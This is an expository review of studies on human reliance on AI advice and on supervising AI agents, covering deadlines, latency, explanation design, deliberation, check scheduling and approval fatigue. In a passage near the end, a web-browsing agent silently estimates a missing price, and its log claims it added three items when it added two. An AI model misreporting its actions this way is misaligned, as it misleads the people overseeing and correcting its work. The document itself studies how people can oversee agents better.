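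Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a deadline with the threat of losing money. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then see an AI's opinion and decide again. Half the AI's opinions were wrong. A correct decision earned a 50-cent bonus. For some reviews, people also lost 80 cents for each wrong decision, and for others they earned the bonus only if they finished within 30 seconds.

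People with the deadline took about 20 seconds on average, while those without one took about 30. The group with the deadline could have worked nearly as slowly as usual and still earned the bonus, but the visible countdown seems to have made them rush. Accuracy fell slightly. One participant said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

The deadline also seems to have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. When the AI gave a written explanation, people with a deadline were less likely to keep a correct first answer after bad advice, which is consistent with deferring to the AI more. But they were also less likely to correct a wrong first answer after good advice. Deference alone can't explain this second effect, because it would have led people to correct more of their mistakes.

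The threat of losing money, by contrast, slowed people down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. (The paper also reports a total time of about 30 seconds both with and without the penalty, which is hard to reconcile with those increases.) Extra time may have made little difference because the task is hard. People are right only about 55% of the time when they judge these reviews unaided, and more thought doesn't help much if they don't know what to look for. Several participants admitted to guessing.

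### Waiting for the AI

A slow AI also gives people time to think, though they may not use it that way. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people make simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help. When the algorithm responded slowly, people followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to reflect on the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

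Delay can also change how good people think an answer is, whatever its actual quality. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found, in seven studies with 1,928 people, that people judged slow predictions less accurate when they came from algorithms but more accurate when they came from humans. Efendić and colleagues' explanation is that people see prediction as hard for humans and easy for algorithms, and so don't take an algorithm's extra effort as a sign of quality. In the first two studies, the effects on judgments of algorithms were small, and participants didn't have to wait. They only read that a prediction had arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause".

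Efendić and colleagues expected the effect to reverse on tasks that people think are hard for algorithms, and gave image recognition as an example. That could explain why Park and colleagues' participants followed a good algorithm more when it was slow. It can't explain why they followed a bad one less when it was slow. That result fits better with participants having used the time to think.

People using a chatbot seem to make much less use of the waiting time. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not significantly affect how many requests people sent, how often they copied the AI's text or how they rated their workload on the NASA-TLX. But they rated replies as less thoughtful after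 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 or 20 (about 6.1), although the same model wrote them all.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they used the time, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next request. Tan and colleagues warn that adding delays on purpose can mislead people into trusting an answer more than they should. They did not measure whether the delays improved people's final work.

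A natural experiment on a French government website found an even larger effect of presentation. Visitors to compar:IA put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer almost instantly instead of having the chatbot write a new one on screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 265 answers that the site had shown both ways. These answers won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

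Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not get noticeably more votes. But doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Most of this drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were around a minute or more. If people use follow-up questions to test an answer, long waits could lead them to check less, although Chen and colleagues did not examine why visitors asked the questions.

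Whether a delay gives people time to think or just makes them wait depends on what they can do during it. Park and colleagues' participants could form their own estimate from an image, but someone who has left a chatbot to write a slogan may have nothing to compare the reply with. People don't always use the time even when the evidence is on screen. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all the seconds they had. Answer-first designs demand more than a fixed delay, like the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, because people have to give an answer before they can continue, though they can still guess.

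## Longer explanations, fuller answers and discussion with the AI

Extra time helps only if people have something useful to think about. An AI system can give them more material, such as an explanation of how a model works, a longer answer or a reply to their objections. This material may reveal an error, but reading it leaves people with less attention for the case.

### How more information can make decisions worse

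Information overload occurs when people get more information than they can take in and compare. Suppose a screen shows an AI's estimate of an apartment's price along with facts about the apartment. Two facts make one pair to compare, but eight facts make 28. Someone who can hold about four chunks of information in mind can't compare all eight facts at once, so they read some and skim the rest. They miss an error in the estimate if noticing it depends on a fact they skimmed or a comparison they didn't make.

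The problem depends on how the facts relate as well as on the amount of text. People can check eight unrelated facts one at a time, but they can spot some errors only by considering two facts together. For example, three bathrooms in an apartment seem normal until someone notices that it has only one bedroom.

The inverted-U hypothesis holds that decisions improve as people get more information, up to a point, and then get worse. Skimming can explain the decline only if the extra information draws attention away from something more useful. Suppose one fact out of twelve would expose an error, and people read four of the facts on the screen at random. They will find the error a third of the time whether the designer shows all twelve facts or a random four. But if the designer can choose four facts with an 80% chance of including the right one, people who see only those four will find the error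 80% of the time. Adding the other eight would cut that to a third.

There is little direct evidence for an inverted U. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, report that people were best at spotting faulty reasoning when the explanation was of medium length. But Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, varied the length of a language model's explanations and concluded that length alone did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy depended on whether the explanation was correct, and wrong explanations often led people into the same errors.

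The evidence that distracting material does harm is better. In *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 34 financial professionals valued a company or asset with GPT-4o's help, and the researchers estimated cognitive load from the transcripts. Higher extraneous load, the effort that comes from how information is presented, went with lower-quality work. This association was about three times as strong as the one for the task's inherent difficulty. The best predictor of a decline in quality was the AI switching to a different task. High load went with a larger drop in quality among less experienced professionals, who also gained more from using the AI's text. These are correlations, so some people may have had messy conversations because they were already struggling.

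### Transparent models and missed errors

People can see how a transparent model reached its answer, which ought to help them notice when the answer is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The model predicted an apartment's price by adding up fixed amounts for each feature, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some people saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also compared a model that used two features with one that used eight. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

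In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model overpriced them. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did transparency make people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment? |
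|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

People in the first two experiments priced ordinary apartments more accurately with a model than without one, though they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its price. They were better at guessing what the transparent two-feature model would predict than the opaque eight-feature one, but they followed it no more closely. People can evidently understand how a model works without knowing when to distrust it.

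Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures in the transparent model distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. When the warning in the fourth experiment pointed out that combination, transparency no longer did significant harm. Pricing the apartments first may have worked for a similar reason, because people had to look at the rooms before they saw any of the model's figures.

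But the researchers found no strong sign that eight visible figures hid the error better than two, as they should have if the amount of information was the problem. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. The transparent eight-feature model did produce the worst estimates for ordinary apartments, though the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiments. Another possibility is that people found the figures persuasive, since seeing that three bathrooms account for $1.05 million of the price gives them a reason to believe a high price. The warning would counter that effect too, so the experiments can't separate distraction from persuasion.

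The researchers suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them, and having software flag unusual cases. A flag is quick to read and directs attention to where an error is likely, but it helps only with the kinds of unusual cases the software can detect.

### Conversations that became hard to follow

A language model's answers vary in length and layout, and people ask it about things they don't understand. Its answers can make a task harder. For example, GPT-4o's abstract reply did so in the logic problem described earlier. Wang and colleagues studied such difficulties in ordinary use by analysing about 43,100 conversations about finance and 41,500 about health. The conversations came from ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025, which people in the US were paid to share.

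The researchers looked for two signs of difficulty:

- **Repeated requests.** A program compared each message with the person's earlier ones in the same conversation. It counted a repeat when the two shared at least two meaningful words and scored 0.72 or more for similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Clarification after a misunderstanding.** A language model trained on labelled examples picked out messages such as "I don't get your answer". It separated these from questions about the subject itself, such as what a term means.

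Wang and colleagues report odds ratios but not how often difficulty arose, so an odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of conversations with a repeated request rose from 1% to 2%, or from 20% to 33%. The table compares conversations that included each kind of task with those that did not, after adjusting for topic, chatbot and features of the text. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

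| Task | Finance: repeated requests | Finance: clarification | Health: repeated requests | Health: clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a specific fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning about a topic | 1.80 | 2.57 | (0.99) | 1.31 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | (1.22) |
| Comparing or optimising options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | (0.90) |
| Analysing personal data | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 2.01 |

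Looking up a fact caused the least trouble in both subjects. Learning about finance caused a lot, even though the person was only asking for an explanation, not handing over a decision. Wang and colleagues conclude that how much authority people give an AI is a poor guide to how much mental effort they will need.

Some of these differences may reflect the number of messages in each conversation, since people who send more messages have more chances to repeat a request. The analysis adjusts for the average length of messages but not for how many there were, and research probably takes more messages than looking up a fact. People also repeat requests for other reasons, such as wanting a second version of an email. Neither measure detects people who misunderstood an answer without realising it, which would be the most dangerous case for a financial or medical decision.

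Longer answers went with fewer signs of difficulty in some cases and more in others. For each additional word in the AI's average answer, the odds of a repeated request were about 0.3% lower, which would make them roughly a quarter lower for 100 extra words. In finance, longer answers went with fewer clarification requests when information density was low, and with more when it was high. Long answers that used short words and sentences went with more misunderstanding. Headings, lists and bold text went with slightly more repeated requests in both finance and health, but with fewer clarification requests in health.

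Wang and colleagues propose that people have a "conversational complexity budget", meaning that they can cope with an answer that is long or dense but struggle with one that is both. This fits cognitive load theory and the finance results, although the clarification pattern did not clearly recur in health. If they are right, telling a chatbot to be brief could backfire, because the chatbot may cut the explanation and leave only the dense part.

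### Discussing a disagreement with the AI

A longer answer still leaves people to accept or reject the AI's advice as a whole. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that let people argue with an AI about parts of a decision. The task was to predict whether an applicant would get a place on a graduate course. It worked in four steps:

1. The person judged how much each part of the application, such as grades or recommendation letters, raised or lowered the chance of an offer.
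2. The AI then showed its own figure for each part, and the system pointed out large differences.
3. The person and the AI discussed any of these in a chat window. The AI could present data, ask questions and challenge the person's reasoning.
4. Both could revise their figures, and the person made the final prediction.

A language model handled the conversation, while a separate prediction model supplied the figures. The AI revised its opinion on each part with this formula:

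new AI opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

Here *U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, as scored by the system. Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 20 percentage points, the person thinks they subtract 10, and *U* is 0.2. A weak argument (*S* = 0.2) would move the AI's estimate to 14, and a strong one (*S* = 0.8) would move it to 5. The formula can only move the AI's estimate towards the person's, so a convincing but mistaken argument makes the AI's advice worse.

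The experiment had 153 participants, all of whom had once been admitted to a graduate course. One group used the discussion system and another saw the AI's prediction with a conventional explanation. Participants in both groups gave their own answers first. A third group worked without AI.

| | AI with explanation | AI with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 52% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
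| Underreliance | 29% | 32% |
| Median time per applicant | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Discussion improved accuracy and reduced overreliance, and underreliance rose slightly but not significantly. Both groups answered first, so answering first can't explain the difference. But judging each part of the application separately may have helped as much as the discussion, and no group judged the parts separately without also having the discussion.

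The researchers chose cases where the AI was right only half the time, so people could safely have ignored its advice. After a discussion, the typical participant moved their estimate less than a tenth of the way towards the AI's, compared with about half of the way for those who saw an explanation. The discussion group was not significantly more accurate than people who had no AI. Discussion may therefore have helped mainly by stopping people from following useless advice.

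With a better AI, the advantage would shrink. If the reliance rates stayed the same, discussion would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold is very rough, because each person judged only four applicants and the rates would probably change with a better AI.

Discussion also took about seven times as long. For 100 applicants, it would add more than five and a half hours and produce seven or eight more correct predictions. That is about 45 minutes for each additional correct prediction, which might be reasonable for a decision about someone's career.

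People did not rate the discussion version as significantly more mentally demanding or effortful, but each person used only one version and could not compare it with another. The discussion group trusted the AI less than people who saw explanations did (4.5 against 5.5 out of seven) and were less satisfied than people working alone. Their lower trust may have been justified, because the model's training data led it to favour American applicants. Of the 48 people in the group, 15 spotted a bias in the AI's opinions, and one asked why it counted an applicant's Asian origin as a negative.

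### Evidence instead of a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a different role for the AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Most systems recommend an answer and defend it. Under his proposal, called evaluative AI, the system helps people test their own ideas:

1. The system may narrow down the options without picking one.
2. The person chooses an option to consider.
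3. The system shows evidence for and against it.
4. The person can examine other options in the same way, and then decides.

A doctor looking at a skin lesion might start with seven possible diagnoses and have the system narrow them to three. If the doctor considers basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system might list the lesion's location and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape and itchiness as evidence against it.

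Miller argues that this is closer to how good decision-makers think. In a study he cites, the trainee anaesthetists who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

He expects evaluative AI to suit important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He also doubts that it would reduce cognitive load, since a recommendation gives people less to consider than evaluative AI does. People who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence.

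Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version in which 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The system calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price category:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the category is right ÷ probability of the feature if it is wrong)

If 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of other houses are, being old has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. A negative weight counts against the category.

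One group saw the AI's predicted category with the evidence for that prediction. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three categories but no prediction. The AI was right on six of the twelve houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence with the prediction hidden | Evidence for all three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
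| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

For the two groups who saw no prediction, overreliance means that their answer matched a wrong prediction, and underreliance means that it differed from a right one. The Brier score measures the gap between how confident people were and whether they were right. Evidence for all three categories improved the score by a small but statistically significant amount. Someone who gave every chosen answer a likelihood of 50% would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that, probably because they were too confident.

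Showing evidence for three categories instead of one did not slow people down, which suggests that more information doesn't have to cause overload if people can use it to compare their options. People who saw evidence for one unnamed category had less to read but found the evidence hard to interpret. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers, and they often ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house. Le and colleagues did not measure workload, so some groups may have worked harder than others in the same time.

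The evidence design also made people miss some good advice. Even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had chosen the right category instead, the design would lead to less accurate decisions than a recommendation once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some of those people must have picked the other wrong category.

Even when the recommendation is hidden, the evidence still comes from the AI, so people who trust only that evidence can't correct the model's mistakes. With equal starting odds, adding up the weights for each category gives the model's prediction. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price and strongly against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the right answer was high.

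Other researchers are extending the approach to medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses in skin images, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies the approach in a longer-term clinical case study. Doctors have more relevant expertise than the participants who priced houses, so they may be better at spotting misleading evidence.

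### When a clarifying question saves work

Some long conversations could be avoided if the AI asked what the person wanted before answering. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) studied this in *From Task Success to Productive Success* by comparing the quality of finished work with the amount of conversation it took. They used 184 completed sessions in which people planned trips, analysed tables or summarised related research with an AI agent. They added 42 sessions in which students used GPT-5.1 to analyse a dataset and make a chart.

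They measured the cost of a conversation in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes:

cost = tokens written by the person + 0.5 × tokens written by the AI

The AI's tokens count for half because people read faster than they write. Someone who writes 200 tokens and receives 2,000 therefore has a cost of 1,200. A language model scored the finished work from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human judges. The researchers then standardised quality and cost within each type of task and subtracted one from the other:

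productivity = standardised quality − standardised cost

Among the trip plans with the highest quality scores, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324, a 70-fold difference. Longer conversations were correlated with better research summaries (0.55) and somewhat better trip plans (0.27), but with worse charts (−0.48). Long conversations may add useful detail to a research summary, but for a chart they may mean that the code keeps failing.

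In the most productive quarter of sessions, the AI asked a question to clarify or redirect the work in 44% of its messages, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. (An appendix gives 51% and 25%.) People in the least productive sessions corrected misunderstandings nearly four times as often (0.83 times per session against 0.22). Imai and colleagues take this as a sign that early questions from the AI save people from making corrections later.

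That is plausible, but the data can't show that the questions saved any work, because nobody randomly assigned the AI to ask them. People with clear goals or easy tasks may have had short conversations whatever the AI did, while difficult tasks may have led to more corrections.

Session length also complicates the comparison. The AI asked an average of 1.81 questions per session in both groups, but the productive sessions were about half as long, so questions made up a larger share of their messages. Because the productivity measure penalizes longer conversations, short sessions also score higher by definition. Questions were more common in the first 30% of productive sessions, but in a short session that may be little more than the opening message.

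The cost formula does suggest when a question is worth asking. Suppose the AI asks a 30-token question about someone's travel budget and gets a 20-token answer, which comes to 35 under the formula. If it guesses wrong instead, the person might write a 60-token correction and receive a new 1,000-token plan, which comes to 560. If the question would prevent that mistake, it is worth asking whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 6%. But if the person wants a single fact, a wrong guess might need only a 10-token correction and a 40-token reply, which comes to 30. The AI should then just answer, because even if its guess were certain to be wrong, the total would be lower than for asking.

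The correlations fit this reasoning. Sessions in which a larger share of the AI's messages were questions tended to be more productive for research summaries and trip plans, where people often leave preferences unstated, but not for tables or charts. However, tokens don't measure how hard a message is to understand or how long it takes to check. A short question about something the person hasn't considered could take more effort than reading a page of text. It could also interrupt their work, like the task switches that were associated with worse work among the financial professionals.

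## How often to interrupt people who supervise AI agents, and what to show them

An AI agent that plans a trip may search for hotels, pick dates, compare flights and fill in forms before anyone sees a result. The user can approve the agent's plan before it starts, approve steps while it works, or review the result at the end.

An agent's early mistake can spoil all its later work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose activity log recorded a click on July 4th while the screenshot showed July 9th. Someone who notices straight away can fix this in seconds. If the agent goes on to book a taxi and restaurants for the wrong days, the person has to find the mistake and the agent has to repeat most of the work. But a person who confirms every click gains little from having an agent, and one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it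 myself".

### How many steps between checks?

Suppose a person checks an agent's work every *n* steps. Each check takes *c* seconds, each step takes the agent *s* seconds, and each step has a small chance *p* of going wrong. Checking then adds *c*/*n* seconds per step. An error is about equally likely to be anywhere since the last check, so the agent has to redo half of the interval on average, which takes *ns*/2 seconds. Errors happen on a share *p* of steps, so

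extra time per step = *c*/*n* + *pns*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

*n* = √(2*c* / (*ps*))

With a 20-second check, 30-second steps and a 5% chance of error, this is the square root of 26.7, or about five steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, per step | Redoing work, per step | Total extra time per step |
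|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| 3 | 6.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| 5 | 4.0 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| 10 | 2.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| 20 | 1.0 second | 15.0 seconds | 16.0 seconds |

The figure for 20 steps is rough, because the formula ignores the chance of a second error in the same interval. A more exact calculation still gives five steps as the best interval. Checking every three or every eight steps instead adds only about a second per step, so a designer doesn't need to use exactly five.

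The time for a check should include the time people need to get back to what they were doing. If that takes another 40 seconds, *c* is 60 and the best interval is about nine steps. People who do other work while the agent runs, like the developers with parallel agents in METR's second trial, also lose less time when the agent repeats a step, so they should check even less often.

Better agents need fewer checks, but the best interval between checks grows more slowly than the error rate falls. If the chance of an error fell a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, the best interval would be only ten times as long, about 52 steps.

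All of this assumes that every check finds the error, that finding it takes no extra time, and that the agent can redo the work. The last assumption fails for actions such as sending an email or permanently deleting a file. If a mistake in such an action would do serious harm, a person needs to approve it beforehand, however reliable the agent is.

### Adding the time it takes to find the error

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model after watching eight people use commercial and open-source agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there.

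The model starts from the last step that the person has confirmed and compares every possible place for the next check. For each place, it adds up

expected time = time to confirm + (chance of no error × best time for the remaining steps) + the sum, over each possible first error, of its chance × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work + best time for the remaining steps)

It then picks the place with the lowest total. The calculation works backwards from the final step, so the best time for the remaining steps is already known when it is needed.

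The square-root formula can also include the time spent looking for an error. If a person spends *g* seconds inspecting each step during the search, *s* becomes *s* + *g*. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulations used 16 image-editing steps, with 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. If each step succeeds 91% of the time, the adjusted formula gives a check about every four steps. At 99%, it gives a check about every 12 steps, while the full model keeps only the compulsory check at the end. At 70%, the formula gives a check about every two steps, while the full model gives one after nearly every step. The formula is unreliable there because a 30% chance of error is too high for it.

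The full model is more useful when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, four steps succeeded 75% of the time and the other twelve 90% or 95% of the time, and the model put more checks around the four weak steps. When all the steps were equally reliable, the number of checks mattered more than their placement. Placing about the same number of checks at random was only slightly slower than following the model's schedule.

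Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking video game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to think about.

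The time saved by intermediate checks depended on when the agent made its error. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The agent made an error in every run the researchers compared. With the success rates they gave the model, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and the extra checks would only have added time to those runs. The average time saved in ordinary use would therefore probably be smaller, although first errors would occur early more often than in the experiment. The experiment supports having some intermediate checks, but not this particular schedule, because no group checked at fixed intervals or after every step.

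The success rates, between 87.5% and 93% per step, also came from outdated agents. Applying the model to a current agent on the same tasks would probably result in far fewer checks.

### When people miss the error they are checking for

Like the square-root formula, Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that checks catch errors. Once a person confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. But in 5 of the 40 runs in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an existing error. Two of these runs involved hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error. In the other three, people could see that the video game had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

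Suppose instead that each check catches an error with probability *d*, and that an error missed at one check has the same chance of coming to light at the next. Errors then survive for longer, and the best interval becomes

*n* = √(2*c* / [*ps*(2/*d* − 1)])

If people catch half of the errors, the interval in the earlier example falls from five steps to three. The formula therefore gives more frequent checks when people are worse at checking. This is sensible if they miss errors at random, but it can backfire if they miss errors because there are too many checks.

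Suppose people catch 90% of errors when they check every five steps, but only 50% when they check every three. The extra time per step would then rise from 8.6 seconds to 13.4, and more errors would remain in the finished work. People may also be less likely to question a mistake once they have approved it, which would worsen the results of checking every three steps.

Hospital staff call this problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, but many of the warnings don't matter for the patient. Doctors get used to dismissing them and sometimes dismiss one that does matter. If reading a warning properly takes 10 seconds and one warning in 200 is important, a doctor has to read for about 33 minutes on average to find an important one. Adding another kind of warning could easily make doctors catch fewer problems, even if each new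 warning is correct.

Approval fatigue is the same decline in attention among people who approve many mostly harmless agent actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, and that testers noticed fewer dangerous requests as they saw more prompts. Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to argue for showing users fewer prompts. The decline among testers is better evidence of fatigue than the high approval rate, which is weak evidence because most of the requests were probably harmless and users should have approved them.

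The difference between prompts and plans might mean that people give more attention to a plan, which they see once and can compare with what they wanted. But people may also reject a plan because they would prefer the work done another way, and they seldom have such a preference about a single command.

### Confident reviews that miss the error

People can also miss an error while they are looking for one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks that everyone had to run, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent" defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

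In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows how far their checking got:

| What participants did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
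|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in different ways, one of them by reading and editing the code directly. The most common failure was to check something but nothing relevant. In 23 tasks, people only did generic checks, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. More checks of the same kind would probably not have helped in either group.

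People's confidence was almost useless as a warning that they had missed a defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. After the first three tasks, everyone saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 to 4.09). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. People who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves nearly a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed it.

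Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect after they found it, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have been enough. Programming skill clearly helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

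Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of this gap is very uncertain because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Still, the gap would fit with alert fatigue if even one success is enough to make people relax.

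### What to show people who review an agent's work

Many agents show a trace, a record of their actions that often includes their stated reasons and screenshots. A full trace contains the evidence people need, but it can be too long to read, and long explanations can also overload people with information. A summary is quicker to read but may leave out the step that went wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise between the two in three studies of a web-browsing agent developed at Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

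In the first study, participants used the agent with its ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the agent had added only two.

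The second study compared three kinds of summary:

- **A flowchart** showed the agent's main actions in order.
- **A cited text** described the answer and how the agent reached it, with links to screenshots.
- **A specification** listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed along the way.

Participants correctly judged 57% of results with the flowchart, 63% with the cited text and 77% with the specification. The specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap, but participants' comments also suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still read the wrong number from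 a page.

In the third study, clicking on a requirement in the specification led to the relevant screenshot in the full trace. Each person judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Trace with linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
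| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (out of seven) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging from the reported averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The small difference in accuracy came entirely from two correct results that people rejected when they had the ordinary trace. So the new interface seems to have helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and it made people more confident when they missed an error. The study was small, and the difference in speed could be due to chance.

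The green ticks beside requirements may explain some of the extra confidence. They were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a tick even when the agent had not met it. Like the language model's explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the ticks were quick to read but gave people no independent evidence.

In the second study, some participants used the list of assumptions to find errors. Unlike ticks, the list can also deal with choices whose right answer depends on what the user wants. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days and gave Washington residents a discount, so the agent had to make assumptions about which prices applied to the family. Asking about every such choice would interrupt people constantly, while listing the choices at the end lets them look for any they disagree with.

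Other evidence is more favourable to diagrams. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary chat window, which showed the agent's progress and final output, with a version that also turned the finished job into a workflow diagram. People could open any step in the diagram to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether the agent had completed jobs such as screening job applications and sorting news articles. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

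The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the job. In one case, the agent wrote lists of books to two sheets instead of three, so the diagram had two branches instead of three. In another, the relevant articles went to the wrong place, and 5 of 6 people noticed with the diagram, compared with 1 of 6 without it. The diagram helped less when the agent treated a fictional place on a CV as being in Europe. That step was correctly positioned in the diagram, so people could find the mistake only by questioning the place on the CV.

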